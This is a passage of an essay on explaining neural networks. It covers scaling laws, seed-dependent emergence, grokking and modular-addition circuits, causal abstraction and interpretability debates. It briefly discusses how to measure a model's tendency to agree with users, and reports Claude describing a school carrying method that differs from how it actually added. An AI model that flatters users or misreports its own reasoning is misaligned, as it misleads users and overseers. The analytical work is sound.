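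The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. A reading test appeared to show no trend, probably because the networks in one study had too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome some of these problems.

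*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that performance on several popular tests improves predictably with the amount of computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts how other networks will do on 66 tasks, using their earlier scores and their losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, while those from a simple S-shaped curve were off by 3.6. Averaging the token losses therefore discards some of the information that researchers need.

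### A smooth curve made of sudden steps

A single network's learning curve could be smooth even if the network learns each skill suddenly, just as a group's curve can be smooth when each learner improves suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn separate skills, which they either have or lack, and that they learn the most useful ones first.

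Suppose that the *k*th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*ᵃ⁺¹, and that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it helps. Once a network has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it could still avoid comes from the later ones, whose shares add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/*n*ᵃ. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, so the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/*N*ᵃ. This is the second term of the scaling law, although no individual skill improved gradually.

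Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 parts to show that this can happen. Each part was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular places of a string of 100 digits was odd or even. They set *a* to 0.4, so the second part came up 38 per cent as often as the first, and the tenth 4 per cent as often. Larger networks learned more of the parts, roughly in order of frequency, and each part was learned only by networks above roughly a certain size. The average loss still followed a power law.

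The results for real language are less clear. Michaud and colleagues tested seven language models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law, but the largest didn't fit it. The loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a certain model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, perhaps because predicting those tokens draws on several skills, as the researchers suppose. This explanation is hard to refute, because almost any gradual improvement could be a series of small jumps. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces, and admit that it might be simpler to regard learning as gradual.

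They also tried to check the frequencies by grouping predictions that seemed to rely on the same parts of a network and measuring how quickly group size fell from the largest group to the smallest. The theory predicted an exponent of −1.08, and they found about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), for example, extends their model but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. So a smooth average can hide sudden changes, but we can't infer from a smooth average that there are any.

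### The same recipe, different networks

Most studies of scaling train one network of each size. But a network's starting weights and the order of its training text are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their seeds.

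At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could usually add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. Someone who trained a single network of each size might therefore see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds. The effect of depth was abrupt even across all the seeds. Networks with too few layers never managed the longer sums, but some networks did as soon as they had enough layers.

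Sceptics have argued that many breakthroughs are a product of strict marking. A network with a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 40 digits right, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right only about 1 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each digit to 99 per cent raises that figure to 67 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a leap. Zhao and colleagues checked this by using a measure that gives credit for near misses, and still found two groups.

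They found the same split in grammar. To turn "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A network that always moved the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't" instead. The question-forming examples in the training text fitted both rules. Most of the six-layer networks learned the English rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences like this one, but some learned the other rule and scored 0. Most of the three-layer networks scored about 70 per cent. If seven in ten of the six-layer networks had learned the English rule, their average would also have been 70 per cent, though no single network would have scored close to that.

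Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, replaced the final layers of each with different random values, and trained each copy further on news articles and some multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the training text, some copies scored almost nothing because they had not learned to answer in the required form, while others did at least as well as guessing. Every copy of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better. These results may not hold for large models trained from scratch.

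The copies' training losses, by contrast, formed a single smooth hump, with no sign of two groups. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on a finding that networks trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. The single hump complicates that finding, which may hold for most abilities but fail for one that a network of that size learns only sometimes.

### "This model tends to agree with users"

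People also generalise about what a single model does, often in words they would use for a person's character. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) tested how stable such traits are by having six models play patients and answer a standard eating questionnaire. The scores hardly changed over 50 separate conversations, typically varying by 2 to 4 per cent in five of the models. But when researchers kept a conversation going on neutral subjects and repeated the questions, the scores of four out of five models drifted upwards. Comparing only separate conversations would therefore have made the trait look fixed.

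Models also answered inconsistently when researchers rephrased the items of a personality test, according to *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025). Averages can be steadier than single answers. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that one group found each model got the same personality type after 30 repetitions, whatever the order of the options.

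The claim that models agree with users has the same ambiguities, though these studies did not measure it. Suppose a user states an opinion on each of 1,000 questions, and the model agrees with 700 of them. "The model agrees with most of these opinions" is then a true approximate generalisation, but the opinions may not have influenced the model's answers. The model might give the same 700 answers when the user states no opinion, perhaps because the user was right about those questions.

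To find a tendency, we need to ask the same 1,000 questions with and without the user's opinion. If the model gives the user's answer 500 times without it and 700 times with it, the opinion adds 20 percentage points on average. The same average could come from a small effect on every question or a complete reversal on 200 of them. As with the clinic's reminders, the opinion may also have the opposite effect on some questions.

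Researchers can distinguish these possibilities more easily in a model than in a person. They can return the model to the same state, change one sentence and run it again as often as they like. This is a much cleaner intervention than hanging a "closed" sign in Ann's café. They can also read the probability of each next token directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers. But they still have to choose which questions, phrasings and earlier conversations to try, and the result may not hold for others.

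A careful version of the claim would therefore be that stating an opinion makes a particular model version more likely to agree, by a certain amount on average across a specified range of questions and contexts. It would not imply that the model will agree with the next user, or that a network with the same design and training text but a different seed would behave the same way.

Something close to a strict law also holds here, because the weights and the text so far fix the probability of every possible next token, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But agreement is not one of the law's terms. To derive anything about agreement from it, someone would first have to decide which possible replies count as agreeing, and whether "You're right, though I'd put it differently" is one of them. This is the problem of bridge laws again, and it arises even though every part of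 the system can be inspected.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of neural networks to resemble the physics of large numbers of particles. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would aim to derive aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, from the rule that updates the weights, without following each weight. They argue that it is already emerging, because researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and because networks, like gases, often become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity.

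One example is sharpness, which measures how strongly the error surface curves in its most curved direction. If a network is at a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley with curvature *λ*, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is *η*, one step takes the network to (1 − *ηλ*)*x*. When *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, the network overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. In experiments where each step uses all the training data, sharpness rises to about 2/*η* and then stays close to it. Theorists can explain that it stops there because overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they understand less well why it rises.

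Researchers have worked out a good part of the derivation of this average-like law, but they have made less progress with scaling laws. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the design of a realistic network. Michaud and colleagues derived a power law, but only by assuming that the usefulness of skills also follows one. That assumption is about language, not about how weights change, just as Boltzmann's assumption about probable arrangements was not part of mechanics. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of learning will also need a theory of data.

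They compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for meaningful parts inside trained networks, to biology. Interpretability is still mostly qualitative, and they think this is natural because meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in photographs, which is why people train networks to do it. They add a third level, psychology, for a model's abilities, personality and goals.

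Sceptics object that researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that networks have only recently become successful enough to provide many of the regularities that need explaining, and that experiments on them are quick. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated, but Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories already help, for example by letting engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. They also argue that people shouldn't leave the work to AI, partly because people will need to understand AI systems to oversee them. These are good reasons to keep looking for laws, though Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate quantities don't seem to obey a simple one.

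The objection most relevant to psychology is that a theory of weights and averages is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's psychology and expect interpretability to connect the two. Zhao's grammar experiment suggests why a connection is needed. Both rules fit the question-forming examples the networks learned from, so the average error on those examples cannot show which rule a network uses. Testing the network on new sentences could show this, but we would have to look inside it to learn how it applies the rule.

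## Can a network's learned behaviour be explained from its parts?

Researchers can inspect and change any part of a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom. The physiologists of Mill's day lacked data about the parts of the brain. If we still can't explain what a network does, the reason can't be a lack of data about its parts.

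Someone can have all the data about a network and still be unable to explain its behaviour. The weights determine what the network does, as the dots in Lewis's example determine whether a picture is cluttered, but nobody can see from a list of a billion weights why the network gets one sentence right and another wrong. A table of its outputs wouldn't explain this either, because different steps can produce the same outputs, as they do in Cummins's two multiplying machines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's states at each layer and its final result matches the network's output.

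*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. The parts in these algorithms are rarely single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look for features, which are usually patterns of activity across many units that correlate with a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a task.

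### From a part to its role

GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most English speakers would. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to make a final group of heads attend less to "John", and that group copies the remaining name into the answer.

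An explanation like this takes several steps, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against confusing them with one another. A researcher often begins by finding that she can read some information from a part's activity. The network may not use that information, since language models can encode grammatical facts that make no difference to their task. To find out whether it does, she has to remove or alter the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

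If disabling a part changes the behaviour, the researcher knows that the part matters but not what it does. This was the difficulty with the transistors that seemed to be for Donkey Kong. An intervention can also disturb other parts. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that could manage without the region. In GPT-2, by contrast, when Wang and his colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads took over some of the copying, so the drop in performance understated what the disabled heads normally contribute.

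To establish what a part does, a researcher needs a prediction that rival accounts of the part don't make. If a group of heads sends later heads a signal about which name to avoid, then giving the group the activity it would have had if Mary had handed over the drink should make the model answer "John". Merely damaging the group should make the model less sure of either name.

She then has to find out how the roles fit together. Before a mouse makes a movement it has planned, certain cells on both sides of its brain are active. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. So each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by studying one side alone.

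The researcher's last step is to check what stays the same in other networks or after further training. She may then have to start again, because the parts she began with may turn out to be specific to one network.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have come closest to completing all these steps for a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, networks with the same basic design as most language models, to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the networks learned to answer the rest correctly.

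Anyone who can read a clock has done this kind of sum. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because turning the hour hand by 300° and then by 90° leaves it pointing at 30°. The network represents each number *a* by a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the points for *a* and *b* by two identities from school trigonometry:

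cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

These are the coordinates of the sum. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

With only one circle, some wrong answer would always score 0.998 when the right one scored 1, which leaves very little margin for error. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

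The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely follow a formula that uses only one of the frequencies. When the researchers replaced these units' activity with the values from the formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network noticeably worse, but removing everything except those five made it slightly better. When they removed the ten patterns of activity that carry the sines and cosines, the average loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27 (in units based on natural logarithms), which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

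The explanation also made sense of what researchers call grokking. The networks memorised their training examples early on but did badly on other pairs until they improved suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the examples. Nanda and colleagues measured how well a network could do with only the five frequencies, and found that the trigonometric method had been growing steadily well before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. Gradual learning therefore looked sudden, which is the reverse of the effect that averaging can have, and the same could have happened with Gallistel's pigeons.

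This case is close to ideal for a reductionist, because the fact that the network adds correctly follows, at least approximately, from what its parts do. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs would also have confirmed that it adds correctly, but would not have explained why. However, the task is tiny, the analysis took a great deal of work by hand, and about 15 per cent of the units do not fit any simple formula well.

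### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks don't all add in this way. They trained networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Networks with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock method, but those with attention fixed at a constant value used another, the "pizza" method. If so, we can't identify learning to add with learning to turn a clock hand.

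The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 all come to 1. The midpoints of these pairs are all on one line through the centre, though at different distances from it, and the third is on the opposite side from the other two. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite slices. This calculation is easier for these networks because they can take a number's absolute value more easily than they can multiply two numbers.

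The method has a weakness. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are those for 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The pizza score is therefore

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where the first factor shrinks towards zero for such pairs. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got only 33 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91 per cent.

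The complete networks answer correctly by either method, so their answers don't distinguish them, but they differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. In the pizza network, this strength depends heavily on the difference between the two numbers, and in the clock network it depends on it much less. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means weaker dependence. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Esfeld and colleagues proposed using side effects like this to divide a psychological kind. The case also seems to meet Polger and Shapiro's strict standard for multiple realisation, since the networks do the same job in different ways.

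McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both groups.

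A prime number such as 59 has no exact groups of this kind. But each unit in the first layer responds to a range of answers that are neighbours on its own circle, and these ranges serve as approximate groups. Neighbours on one circle are scattered around another, so the network can find the answer from the overlap between groups. McCracken and colleagues found such units in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. When they replaced the units with idealised versions, the networks still got every sum right across a wide range of training settings. They also predicted that networks need only about as many circles as the logarithm of the number they divide by, and the counts fitted this prediction well. They don't know why some networks with a single hidden layer use every possible frequency instead.

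They describe the clock and the pizza as "different realizations of one algorithmic template". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and denied that there were two methods to unify. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock network's activity formed the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network's, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

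That may be too strong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained by several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's measure, even further from the pizza than the original clock network. The measure concerns the final scores, and the disc is in an earlier layer, so both findings could be right. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial set of pure pizza scores, which is a reason for caution about formulas that fit well.

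Researchers may have discovered multiple realisation in these networks, or they may have described one method too finely. Bechtel and Mundale had suspected philosophers of creating variety by mixing coarse descriptions of minds with fine descriptions of brains. Here the right description depends on what we want to explain. The overlapping groups explain why all these networks add correctly, but we need the finer description to explain why one network is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of its circle. Some variety also remains on the later account, because networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, keep both positions separate and form no disc.

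A poor choice of description can also hide a simple method altogether. Networks that learned to *multiply* and take the remainder seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, and researchers took this as a sign of a more obscure method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had been using frequencies suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 7. For example, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 6 by 4, we can add the exponents to get 3⁷, which leaves 3, the same remainder as 24. When the numbers are relabelled by their exponents, they go round a clock again, and the network's activity falls into a few clear frequencies. Researchers had enough data about the network but lacked the right categories for describing it, which is what Fodor said a neuroscientist would lack even if brains were in plain view.

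### Swapping states

In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a general test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The test is based on causal abstraction, a relation that holds between a detailed causal description and a simpler one when changing something in the first has the same effects as the corresponding change in the second.

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 7. In the first run, we replace the state that we think holds 1 + 2 with the corresponding state from the second run, which should hold 4 + 5, or 9. If we are right about the algorithm and the state, the network should now answer 9 + 3, or 12. If the state instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the answer would be 1 + 12, or 13. We can repeat this with many pairs of runs and count how often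 the network gives the predicted answer.

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a version of the test on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. The model's behaviour under such swaps matched that of an algorithm that checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, then combines the results.

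The mapping between network states and the algorithm's variables serves as a bridge law. It can assign the value 9 to many different states, just as many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. But it has to meet a stricter standard than a bridge law that only records which states occur together, because it must also hold when we change the network's states ourselves. Moulines worried that a mathematical match between two theories might be an accident. A match that survives such interventions is much less likely to be accidental. A neuroscientist who had such a mapping for Ann could put her brain in the state for believing that the café is shut, then check whether she did what someone with that belief and her other wants and beliefs would do.

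### More explanations than one

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether this kind of evidence leads to a single explanation. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the team could search all the candidate explanations. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret a single circuit. When they started from algorithms instead, several could pass the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could match several sets of states.

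The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem is worse if we allow any mapping. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. They also found such mappings in practice. With flexible enough mappings, untrained language models with random weights passed 100 per cent of the swaps for the task about Mary and John, although they could not do the task.

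The mapping, rather than the network, had performed the computation. Someone could similarly claim that a photograph of a blackboard calculates the sum written on it, using a rule for reading the answer that tells us to add up the numbers in the photograph. Sutter's mappings could likewise include the calculation, and could also select whichever internal state happened to produce the answer the algorithm required. Philosophers know the problem from Putnam, who argued in 1988 that any ordinary object carries out any finite computation if we are free to label its states as we like. Thirty years earlier, he and Oppenheim had guarded against a similar trick by requiring that each level be described in its normal vocabulary.

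The usual safeguard in interpretability is to allow only linear mappings, which read a value from a weighted sum of the units' activity. A random network is much less likely to pass under this restriction. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction is justified only if trained networks store information in that form, and that we have no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. In a philosophical defence of causal abstraction, also from 2025, Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard tie the question to generalisation and prediction, so that a mapping is acceptable if it keeps working on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Trying the same kind of mapping on an untrained network is a sensible further check, since if the method succeeds on that network, its success on a trained one shows nothing.

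Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a single explanation. If an explanation lets us predict and control the network, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations would too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, its cells and the molecules in the cells, and none of these is the only mechanism.

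Williams and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activity from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. With a longer list, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. This may be as ordinary as dividing dogs into breeds, though researchers have treated it as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features.

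This reply works for explanations that differ in detail, but not for ones that contradict each other. If one algorithm adds the first two numbers first and the other adds the last two first, they can't both describe the same steps in the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one underlying explanation, its actual sequence of computations, but that the best description of it depends on what people want to do and which concepts they already have. This seems right to me about the steps, but the hard part is finding evidence that would rule out wrong accounts of them. The swap test can do that only if we restrict the mapping before we see the results.

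### Inside a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. They train a substitute for part of the model, built from features that are mostly inactive on any given text and so are easier to label. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to others and to the answer. Because the substitute is an approximation, they check the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

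In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

Another prompt was 36 + 59. The model estimated the size of the answer on one path and worked out its last digit on another, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A system's account of its own reasoning may come from text about reasoning in its training data.

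The Anthropic researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captures only part of what happens, and it doesn't explain why the attention heads attend to the words they do. A graph also explains an event, in Sober's sense, and not a law. It shows why the model answered "Austin" this time. To explain why the model is generally good at capitals, we would need to know that the same route operates across many prompts. The swap to California is initial evidence that it does.

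Some findings cover a whole class of cases. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along its axis so that it also records size, and add them by something like the clock method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in a network that produces images of the answers. So the findings from small networks apply more widely, although addition is still far simpler than most of what a language model does.

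A 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders that were trained separately. Individual features often differed between training runs, but the broader spaces of activity that the features covered were much the same. If so, a generalisation about those spaces is more likely to hold than one about a single feature.

### How much to aim for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that people need to understand powerful models before relying on them, and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most of the models' problems by 2027. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in an essay the next month that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They pointed to years of effort with few practical results. A model can take up a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation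 short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting instead with patterns across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of reductionism, but explanations could still be too long, since even a high-level mechanism could have millions of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field depends on an unproved conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they offer no argument for it. A network might rely on concepts that nobody could learn, and then even a faithful explanation would not help us.

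Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, has adopted less ambitious goals. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple linear probe (a weighted sum of the units' activity) at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it gave work on them a lower priority. In December it announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda had himself taken apart the network that adds, so his support for this change is some evidence of how hard complete reverse-engineering is.

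Others have kept the larger aim but changed the networks. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Because these models have so few connections, the researchers could pick out small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. But the models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and explaining them doesn't yet explain the models people use.

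Philosophers who defend the programme mostly ask for less than a full account but more than a collection of useful tricks. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining a network's outputs one at a time, each for a separate purpose, won't tell us how the network works as a whole, which we need to know to make it safe. They want researchers to coordinate many methods, as biologists do. Marcin Rabiza describes the work as breaking a system into parts that matter to its function, locating them, and putting them back together to see whether they account for the behaviour. Most interpretability research has concentrated on the first two steps. Williams and colleagues argue that careful studies of behaviour, especially of odd failures, can narrow down the possible mechanisms, as the rats' reaction times did for Weber's law.

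Even a complete account of a model would leave some behaviour unexplained. People increasingly use models inside larger systems that search the web, run programs and pass messages to other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the behaviour of such a system may depend on how its components interact, much as the price of bread depends on more than one baker's thoughts.

The modest aims may be enough for many purposes. A probe that detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows why it works, just as a barometer is useful to a sailor who knows nothing about air pressure. But the sailor can't tell when the barometer will mislead him, for instance if someone carries it up a mountain. Someone who relies on a probe is in the same position when developers retrain the model or users phrase their requests in new ways. She can test the probe on the new cases she thinks of, but knowing what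 the probe is picking up and what the model does with it would help her think of the right ones.
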